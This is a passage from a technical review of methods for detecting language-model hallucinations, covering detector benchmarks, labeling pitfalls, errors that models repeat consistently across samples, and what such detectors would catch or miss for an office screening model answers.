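HalluScan is more useful for showing how base rates affect F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate. Cherif set thresholds on one dataset, applied them to another, and averaged the F1 scores of the six detectors. Thresholds set on TruthfulQA gave an average of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have given 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05. A detector with an F1 of 0.85 can therefore do worse than flagging every answer, and a threshold set on a dataset where most answers are wrong is almost useless on one where few are.

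### OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet, the unified benchmark by Li and colleagues, provides much stronger evidence because all its detectors score the same answers from four open models. Its datasets include summaries, code and tool use as well as questions. The researchers trained and tested on separate parts of each dataset. The table shows how much each detector's average AUROC varied between the four models.

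| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number from 0 to 1 that the model gives for its own answer | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples and their probabilities | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment variant | Five samples | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on whether its answer is correct | 0.67 to 0.72 |
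| ICR Probe | A probe trained on changes between the model's layers | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| MIND | A probe trained on the model's activations | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | A probe trained on the model's activations | 0.73 to 0.78 |

The best probes lead, but they had the advantage of training on marked answers to questions from the same dataset as the test questions, while the detectors in the top five rows had no training. An office that can mark a few hundred of its own answers could give a probe the same advantage, but it might lose that advantage if it buys a ready-trained detector. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested methods that flag unsupported passages, using 6,461 human-annotated examples from six kinds of task. Detectors with extra training often did well on the kind of data they had trained on and worse on other kinds. Prompting a model to reason about the text was more robust.

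The kind of task also made a large difference. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, every detector scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on every model. On tool use, where the model must choose a program and fill in its inputs, SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93. An office that uses a model to summarise case files can expect results closer to those for news summaries. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, semantic entropy scored only 0.54 to 0.60, including on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

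Some individual results are based on very few answers. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so it can change only in steps, which are larger when there are fewer pairs. All the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA fit steps of 1/128, which implies that the test had about 64 or 128 pairs. If so, it included at most eight wrong answers or at most eight correct ones. Self-evaluation scored 0.97 on this test, and that result alone raised its question-answering average for this model from 0.74 to 0.77.

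None of the benchmark's more than 1,000 AUROCs is below 0.50, although many are only just above it and chance alone should have pushed some below. The most likely explanation is that the software reversed scores that ranked answers backwards. The paper describes this step for two detectors, which learn the direction from training answers. If the other detectors' scores were reversed after the test, their weakest results are too high. For example, a useless detector might get an AUROC of 0.45 on one small test and 0.55 on another, an average of 0.50. Reversing its scores on the first test would change the 0.45 to 0.55 and raise the average to 0.55.

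### Rates at fixed thresholds

Both benchmarks rank detectors by AUROC but don't report what share of errors a detector catches at a given false alarm rate. Two studies from earlier sections give enough data for the 1,000-answer calculation. The table assumes that 100 of the 1,000 answers, or 1,000 names and dates, are wrong.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of passes that are wrong |
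|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement among five samples (Arana and colleagues) | 60% | 9% | 141 | 43% | 4.7% |
| Semantic entropy on names and dates (Obeso and colleagues) | 39% | 10% | 129 | 30% | 7.0% |
| Trained probe on names and dates (Obeso and colleagues) | 72% | 10% | 162 | 44% | 3.3% |

Only the bottom two rows are directly comparable, because Arana and colleagues used different models and mostly short, structured answers. Even the probe would leave 28 errors among the 838 items it passed. Without any detector, 10% of the items would be wrong, so semantic entropy reduces the risk of error in this example by less than a third.

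### Labels from word overlap

All these rates depend on correctly marked answers. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, because marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference answer share in the same order, divides its length by the length of each text, and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. Researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3.

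Two invented answers to the question about sotorasib, with "KRAS G12C" as the reference, show how this can fail.

| Answer | Words shared | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "KRAS G12D" | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | Correct |
| "Sotorasib is a medicine that works by binding to the mutant protein known as KRAS G12C" | 2 of 16 | 0.22 | Wrong |

With a two-word reference, ROUGE-L marks any answer of 12 words or more as wrong, whatever it says.

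Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this distorts detector results. They had people mark 200 answers by Mistral 7B, many of them chosen because ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, disagreed on them. People agreed that about 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge model. The sample was deliberately difficult, so neither percentage applies to answers in general, but the judge model was clearly better than ROUGE-L at marking answers.

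The researchers then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. The table shows the average AUROC over three question sets, with prompts that contained no worked examples.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
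| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The largest fall was in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the loss by the lower score, but as a share of the starting score the drop is 31%. For Llama, two of the three detectors hardly changed, so word overlap doesn't inflate every published result. The problem is worst when a model writes more than the reference answer contains. Adding five worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format reduced most of the differences.

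Other automatic measures of similarity are no more reliable than ROUGE-L. On Llama's answers, four alternatives, including BERTScore, matched the judge's labels less well. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six groups of measures across 37 models and found that they often failed to match human judgement. Evaluation by GPT-4 gave the best results overall.

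The definition of a wrong answer can also favour one kind of detector. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined word overlap with a rule that counts a question as safe only if at least 18 of 20 samples match the reference, so a question the model gets right 15 times out of 20 counts as a hallucination. Agreement scores will do well under this rule because the samples for such a question necessarily disagree.

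### Labels from a judge model

A judge model needs checking too. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three experts independently marked 200 cases, and GPT-4's labels matched their consensus on 97%.

Even a judge that is 97% accurate may not be accurate enough when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge mislabels 3% of both right and wrong answers at random. It will correctly mark about 19 answers as wrong, but also about 29 correct ones, so most of the answers it marks as wrong will be right. A detector that catches 70% of errors and falsely flags 20% of correct answers would then seem to catch only 40% of errors. If the judge and the detector tend to make the same mistakes, the measured rate could instead be too high. An office where errors are rare should therefore have a person check every answer the judge marks as wrong,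 and a random sample of the rest.

OpenHalDet took its labels from GPT-4o mini, and Li and colleagues caution that these are not human-certified. Two studies can also get different results with the same judge. OpenHalDet and Janiak and colleagues both tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and labels from GPT-4o mini, but OpenHalDet found an AUROC of 0.71 and Janiak and colleagues found 0.83. OpenHalDet drew five samples and left out refusals, while the other study drew ten and counted refusals as wrong. Nobody has isolated the effect of each choice, but the gap of 0.12 is larger than most differences between rival detectors.

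### Answer length as a detector

Janiak and colleagues also tested detectors that ignore meaning and measure only length. The table gives average AUROC against the judge's labels when the prompt included worked examples.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.75 | 0.61 |
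| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length, perhaps because a model keeps adding text to support a mistake. Length can therefore be a sign of error on some question sets, but it is a fragile one because an instruction to answer in full sentences would lengthen right and wrong answers alike.

Answer length also explains part of the trouble with word-overlap labels. EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, so the detector and the labels agreed for a reason unrelated to truth. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times, AUROC under word-overlap labels on Natural Questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the repetition added no information.

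An office can check whether a detector is only picking up on answer length by also scoring its test answers by length alone. A detector that does no better than length isn't worth paying for. Even if it does better, the office should check its detection rate separately for short and long answers.

### Easy questions and old models

Some test sets make errors unusually easy to find, as SAC3's prime-number test did by using only prime numbers. A trivia test can also mislead a court office, because the model's wrong answers to trivia may be guesses, while its wrong answers to legal questions may repeat a common misunderstanding.

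Many detectors were also first tested on models that are now several generations old. SAPLMA, for example, was first tested on LLaMA 2 and the even older OPT, according to the list of original tests compiled by Li and colleagues. HalluScan, OpenHalDet and the re-evaluation by Janiak and colleagues use later models, but these are all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none of the three studies tests a commercial frontier model.

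In the studies described so far, the most recent commercial models tested with a detector are GPT-5.4, tested by Pawar and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, tested by Arana and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. A newer model will probably make fewer errors, so a smaller share of flags will be worth checking. It may also repeat a larger share of its remaining errors in every sample, and an agreement score would then catch a smaller share of them. An office should therefore repeat its own test whenever its supplier changes the model, even if the detector stays the same.

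## Wrong answers that the model repeats with confidence

A self-consistent error is the same in every sample, so it gets the same agreement score as a well-known fact. An office that finds its checks missing such errors might try drawing more samples, but how much that helps depends on how strongly the model favours the wrong answer.

### What more samples can reveal

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p each time, the chance that n samples all give it is pⁿ. The last column of the table shows how many samples it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one other answer.

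| Probability of the wrong answer | All 10 samples agree | All 30 samples agree | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.002% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 2,995 |

If a model repeats the same wrong answer with probability 0.9 on each sample, going from ten samples to thirty is worthwhile. At 0.99, the extra twenty samples expose only a few more errors. A 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer would then take 299 samples per question, which is more than most offices would pay for.

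Even when another answer turns up, it may not help detect the error. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 will typically appear in 27 samples out of 30, and if the other three agree with one another, the entropy is 0.33 nats. A correct answer with the same probability typically gives the same split and score. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's probability for an answer, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when the model gives both the same probability.

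*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that drawing more samples or raising the temperature reduced agreement only slightly on TruthfulQA. All the samples fell into one group for 46% of questions with three samples and for 40% with ten. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the 40% only to 38%. These figures include correct answers, so they measure how often the samples show no disagreement for a score to detect, not how often the model is wrong.

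### Errors that remain as models grow

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues tested nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, and counted the errors that each model did and did not consistently repeat. For each question, they recorded the model's answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as equivalent, and inconsistent otherwise.

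Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

The low temperature makes more errors look self-consistent. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each token probability and then rescales. If an answer depends on one token with a probability of 0.9 and one rival at 0.1, this raises the 0.9 to nearly 0.99, and the chance that all 15 samples agree rises from 21% to 83%. The strict rule makes fewer errors look self-consistent, because 16 answers form 120 pairs and one misjudged pair is enough to classify a self-consistent error as inconsistent. The totals therefore depend a good deal on the method. The comparison between model sizes is more trustworthy, since every model was tested under the same rule, although the trend may not continue in commercial models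 much larger than these.

### How detectors perform on each kind of error

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three from the first experiment and one from Mistral. They built two test sets with the same number of errors for each combination of model and question collection. Both sets included correct answers, but the errors were self-consistent in one and inconsistent in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and collection.

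| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other collection | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to look more suspect than wrong ones. This happens with semantic entropy because the researchers chose self-consistent errors. The samples for such an error agree, so its entropy is zero or close to it, while the samples for some correct answers vary. Suppose every error scores exactly zero and 28% of the correct answers score higher. If each error is paired with each correct answer, the error scores lower in 28% of the pairs and ties in the other 72%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC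 is 0.36.

The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples, so selecting errors that repeat across samples didn't guarantee that the detectors would fail. They still did worse on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations. Token probability did little better than guessing, which makes sense if the model repeats an answer because it gives that answer a high probability. The probes kept much more of their accuracy, so the model's activations hold some information about these errors that doesn't appear in its answers. Adding a probe on a second model's activations improved the results further.

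### How common repeated errors are

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of hallucinations a model repeats. It tests four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. The PopQA questions are about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

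The researchers drew three samples per question and counted a hallucination if none contained the correct answer. They called the hallucination a "ghost" if at least two of the three wrong answers matched, and "flickering" otherwise. In one ghost case, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. In a flickering case, it gave "various", James Horner and The Doors as the composer of *The Mission*, instead of Ennio Morricone.

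The table shows the share of hallucinations that counted as repeated, as a range across the three collections. The first column of figures is based on the words shared between short answers. The second is based on mutual entailment between the first sentences of the responses.

| Model | Repeated, by shared words | Repeated, by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65% to 77% | 20% to 44% |
| Dream | 16% to 30% | 7% to 20% |
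| Qwen2.5 | 59% to 77% | 23% to 42% |
| Llama 3.1 | 62% to 67% | 37% to 56% |

The overall range of 16% to 77% drops to 7% to 56% under a stricter test of whether two answers match. That test may be too strict, since two sentences can name the same sport but differ in some other detail.

Two matching answers out of three is also a loose standard. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, it will appear in at least two of three samples 65% of the time, but in all of ten samples only 0.6% of the time. Many of these "ghosts" would look suspect if agreement were scored over ten samples. Some aren't errors in the usual sense. For example, when asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it could not determine which one was meant.

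The earlier results also vary widely, from about 40% of errors for Arana and colleagues to as much as 99% for Pawar and colleagues. Nobody can yet give a general figure, so an office should count the repeated errors in its own test set.

Whether a model repeats a wrong answer depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream failed on 347 of the same questions. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 of them, but Dream repeated its own on only 67 of those 248. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

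### Removing the circularity

Darshan and colleagues found that disagreement between samples separated flickering hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated hallucinations. Within each combination of model and collection, the AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 lower for repeated hallucinations than for flickering ones.

This comparison is circular. The researchers sorted the hallucinations by how much the samples agreed, then scored them by how much the samples disagreed. The correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.94 to −1.00, so a large gap was guaranteed. Similarly, semantic entropy was bound to fail on the errors that Tan and colleagues selected because the samples agreed.

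To find out how much of the gap was real, Darshan and colleagues kept the two groups of hallucinations fixed and changed the score.

| Score | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between short answers (circular) | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Different words in the full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Distance between embeddings of the full responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Signals from the writing process of one sample (diffusion models only) | 0.04 to 0.16 |

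The gap shrinks but never disappears. The middle two scores are still not fully independent of the sorting, because they use the same three samples and the full responses contain the short answers. The researchers therefore ran another test on LLaDA with 18 samples for each of 50 questions per collection. They used nine to sort the hallucinations and the other nine to score them. The average gap in word differences was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA, but only 0.07 on PopQA. With embeddings, the PopQA gap was 0.02, too small to mean much with so few questions.

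The method in the bottom row of the table does not compare samples. A diffusion model settles on some tokens earlier than others, and a classifier learns from when the model settles on each token and how confident it is at that point. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated hallucinations, so they are harder to detect but still detectable. The results were less conclusive for Dream, where only one of the three gaps was statistically significant.

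### Consistency and confidence as separate signals

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts hallucinations by consistency, meaning whether the samples agree, and by confidence, meaning whether the model gives its tokens high probabilities. A model can have either without the other, and the four possible combinations give *DECK* its name.

| | Answer changes between samples | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probabilities | Drift: agreement scores and judge models can detect it | Entrenched: only an independent judge model can detect it |
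| Low token probabilities | Confabulation: all three kinds of detector can detect it | Knotted: token probabilities and judge models can detect it |

DECK uses "confabulation" more narrowly than Farquhar and colleagues do, since their definition would also cover drift.

Drift can occur when one word determines the answer and the other words are easy to predict. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the decisive digit of a year, with a probability of 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.88, which looks high, but the year changes from sample to sample. A knotted error can arise when one wrong answer can be worded in many ways. If a model is equally likely to begin with "Uppsala", "At Uppsala" or "The University of Uppsala", the first token has a low probability even though every sample names the same place.

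When an error is entrenched, the model's answers agree with each other and have high token probabilities, so neither signal reveals the error. A judge model can help if it has learned the right answer, but it may have learned the same misconception from similar training text. Chauhan therefore specifies an independent judge.

Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 questions from each of four collections. HaluEval contains questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and SelfAware contains questions that nobody can answer. Each cell below lists the AUROCs of the best agreement score, the best token-probability score and the best judge model, in that order.

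| Questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81, 0.79, 0.84 | 0.65, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.63 |
| HaluEval | 0.66, 0.64, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.54 |
| PopQA | 0.67, 0.70, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.69, 0.73 |
| SelfAware | 0.59, 0.50, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 |

On TriviaQA and HaluEval, every kind of detector did worse on the two commercial models than on Llama. Chauhan attributes this to a shift towards entrenched errors in stronger models, which would fit the trend that Tan and colleagues found. But on PopQA, agreement scores and GPT-4o's token probabilities worked better on the commercial models, so the shift can't fully explain the results.

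Marking errors may account for some of the difference. The software marked an answer wrong if it didn't contain the reference answer word for word. By this rule, GPT-4o got about 98 of the 500 trivia questions wrong, and Llama 205. If the rule wrongly rejected the same number of correct answers from each model, those answers would make up a larger share of GPT-4o's supposed errors and pull its AUROC further towards 0.5. All the figures in the table are slightly inflated, because Chauhan picked the best of four to six scores in each family after seeing the results.

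Chauhan's attempt to confirm the grid with outside labels is less convincing than the grid itself. He predicted that questions about famous subjects would produce entrenched errors, and most of the answers to those questions did fall in the entrenched cell. But the count included correct answers, and a correct answer about a famous person is normally both consistent and confident. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the results for famous subjects didn't differ clearly from those for ordinary ones.

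### Questions that have no answer

Almost every detector performs close to guessing on SelfAware. On GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores Chauhan tested were below 0.5, and P(True), a score based on asking the model about its own answer, fell to 0.33. The proposed explanation is that the models make up answers confidently and repeatedly, and that a judge model can't determine the answer either. Chauhan recommends filtering out and refusing such questions before any scoring.

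However, the test can't show that GPT-4o and Gemini repeat their made-up answers. The best agreement score on this collection counted exact matches in wording and gave every response a zero, so it contained no information about consistency. The marking was also crude, because a response counted as correct only if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". By that rule, 88% to 93% of the responses were fabrications, but these could include sensible replies that philosophers disagree about the question.

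If a caseworker asks the model why a claimant missed an appointment and the reason isn't in the file, the model may give the same plausible reason in every sample. The answer will then get a high agreement score and pass. Checking first whether the file contains an answer would catch this without repeated sampling.

The studies by Tan, Darshan, Chauhan and their colleagues are available as preprints, although Chauhan thanks reviewers and an area chair in *DECK*, which suggests that a conference has reviewed it. All the studies tested short answers to factual questions, so they don't show how often discharge letters or legal memos contain errors that a model repeats.

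### What gets through in 1,000 answers

The earlier calculation assumed that a detector catches 70% of all errors. Suppose instead that, of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the model repeats 60 across samples and varies the other 40. An agreement check flags 90% of the varying errors. Repeated errors score the same as correct answers, so the check flags both at its 20% false alarm rate.

It then catches 36 varying errors and 12 repeated ones, a detection rate of 48%. Of the 52 errors that pass, 48 are repeated. The table compares this case with two others.

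| Repeated errors | Varying errors | Errors caught | Errors passed | Repeated errors among those passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 76 | 24 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 48 | 52 | 48 | 6.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 21 | 49 | 48 | 6.2% |

The bottom row shows a better model that makes 30 fewer varying errors. Without a detector, the number of errors reaching the official would fall from 100 to 70. With the detector, it falls only from 52 to 49, because the detector already caught most of the errors that the better model avoids.

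The assumed 20% may be too high. If the repeated errors are more consistent than correct answers, as in most of Tan and colleagues' tests, the detector will flag them less often than it flags correct answers. If it flags none of them, 64 errors pass in the middle row.

An official can learn from a low agreement score that the model is unsure, but learns much less from perfect agreement. In the middle row, about one in 15 answers that pass is still wrong.

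### Misconceptions and default answers

Researchers have proposed several causes of repeated errors, but none has been shown to explain most of these errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that they may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training on example answers, but leave the question open.

The best evidence that models repeat misconceptions from their training text comes from TruthfulQA, where most errors stayed the same when Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompt. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't trace any particular error to that text. It also comes from questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

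Using PopQA, Darshan and colleagues measured how well a subject's popularity predicts whether a model repeats a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.41, so repeated errors were, if anything, more common for obscure subjects. If repetition in the training text were the main cause, they should be more common for famous subjects, which people write about most.

Some of those errors may have a different cause. Chauhan points out that PopQA uses fixed questions such as "What is X's occupation?". When GPT-4o or Gemini doesn't recognise a name, it sometimes repeatedly gives the most common answer to that kind of question, such as "politician". The answer "baseball" for Masahito Noto may have arisen the same way, if the model associates Japanese athletes with baseball. Such an answer is a guess, but it appears in every sample because the model strongly favours it. An official reading about an unknown person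 in a small town should be wary of details that would fit almost anyone in that position.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models with students who guess on hard exam questions when they are unsure. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will end up with one that guesses.

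*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, traces hallucinations to two stages. Learning to predict the next word creates some statistical pressure to hallucinate, and tests that count only accuracy then reward unwarranted guessing. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer.

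This explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it would give the same wrong answer each time. In *Why language models hallucinate*, the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Comparing the three answers would have exposed the guessing. Guessing produces a repeated error only when the model strongly favours one answer, as with "politician".

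*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, makes the same complaint about existing tests and introduces one that penalises wrong answers. A correct answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. If the chance of being right is p, guessing changes the score by p − (1 − p) on average, so it helps only when p is above 0.5. The original version had 6,000 questions in six areas, including health and law. The paper reports that the best model at launch scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.

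A new version has since dropped the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives each model's accuracy, its net score and a "hallucination rate". This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in the table are calculated from these, assuming the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

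| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly correct or declined | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. For an office that prefers a blank to an error, Gemini 4 Carbon looks like the better choice on this test. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

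The hallucination rate shouldn't be used alone, because a model can lower it by declining nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, ranked first on the September list with a hallucination rate of 1%. These figures also don't measure how many of its wrong answers a model would repeat. Willingness to abstain helps most when the model assigns its answer a low probability. A model that gives a misconception a probability of 0.99 will answer under either scoring rule.

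### Training that narrows the answers

Developers usually train a model in stages. A base model learns only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Liu used TruthfulQA questions to measure how often all of a model's samples fell into one group before and after these stages.

| Model | Stage | All samples in one group |
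|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Fully trained | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | Base | 0.0% |
| Zephyr | After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% |
| Zephyr | After preference training | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | After preference training | 0.5% |

Qwen3's answers became far less varied after training. Zephyr's narrowed only a little overall, mainly during preference training, and Tulu 3's hardly changed. The effect evidently depends on the training recipe, so an office can't assume that every trained model gives less varied answers.

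Such training has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that a user can't easily undo it. If the training raises the probability of a favoured answer from 0.7 to 0.99, the chance that ten samples all give that answer rises from 3% to 90%, whether or not it is right.

Some of the difference in Qwen3 could come from how Liu grouped the answers. The main method compares pairs of neighbouring words, and base models often don't answer in a set format, so the base model's samples may have looked different even when they contained the same answer. The results also don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a model that has learned to answer correctly should give consistent answers. Liu, an independent researcher working alone, shows that training can make answers more uniform, but not how often it makes a model repeat one wrong answer where its errors used to vary.

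Token probabilities kept more of their variety than the answers did. After fine-tuning and preference training, Zephyr retained 66% of its base model's per-token entropy. On questions whose samples all fell into one group, an agreement score gives every answer the same value, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.60 on these questions, which is better but still too weak to rely on.

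### Early errors that later text builds on

In a long document, a model can repeat an error because the error is already in the text it has written. If it has put a witness at the wrong university, it will tend to give her a supervisor and a thesis that fit that university.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers by open models. For each claim, a Claude model searched the web and decided whether the evidence supported it. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. That model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

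A difficult topic could produce the same pattern without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. In another experiment, a stronger model helped adjust the token probabilities after the first error, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. This supports a causal link, but an office would have to run the stronger model alongside to use the method.

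Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on follow-on errors than on the errors that started a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.17 nats on follow-on errors and 0.26 nats on first errors. Across four model sizes, follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common as first errors. This is a practical reason to check the claims around a flagged one. If a detector flags the university, an official should also check the supervisor and the thesis, even if their scores are low.

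The title of Chakrabarti's paper makes larger models sound less reliable than they are. In one test, the share of unsupported claims from Qwen3's smallest model rose from about 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, while the 32-billion-parameter model's share rose from about 11% to about 28%. The larger model's share grew far more in relative terms, but even its last claims were much better supported than the smaller model's first ones. The labels still need a human check, which Chakrabarti lists as future work.

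### Errors on facts the model knows

Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can produce the right one. Chakrabarti cites a 2025 paper by Simhi and colleagues, *Trust me, I'm wrong*, that reports such errors. Neither missing knowledge nor random variation between samples explains them.

A small illustration is the number 3691, which GPT-3.5 recognised as prime only when Zhang and colleagues reworded the question.

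These errors are easier for a screening tool to handle than misconceptions, because rewording the question a few times may produce the correct answer even when repeating the original question thirty times would not.

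## Adding a second model or the model's internal signals

If a model gives the same wrong answer under every wording of a question, evidence against that answer has to come from something other than the model's answers. A better agreement score probably won't help. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well any such score could do by training a neural network on tables of how strongly each of a model's samples entailed the others, with labels for the questions the model got wrong. The network could use any pattern in the tables, yet the best existing agreement scores came very close to its AUROC.

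Detectors can also use the model's token probabilities, its internal workings or a second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) report results for some of these signals on repeated errors alone. Liew et al. call these errors "stubborn hallucinations". The table gives the range of AUROCs in each study.

| Signal | Access needed | *Too Consistent to Detect* | Liew and colleagues |
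|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 0.46 to 0.63 | – |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| Probe on activations | Model weights | 0.69 to 0.86 | – |
| Gradient sensitivity | Model weights | – | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Stated confidence | Text | – | – |
| Judge model | Text | – | – |
| Agreement with a second model's answers | Text | – | – |

The two studies used different models and questions, so figures can't be compared across the two columns. The evidence on repeated errors is indirect for the signals that need only text.

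### Token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True)

Token probability is the cheapest signal because it needs only one answer, but it does little better than guessing on repeated errors.

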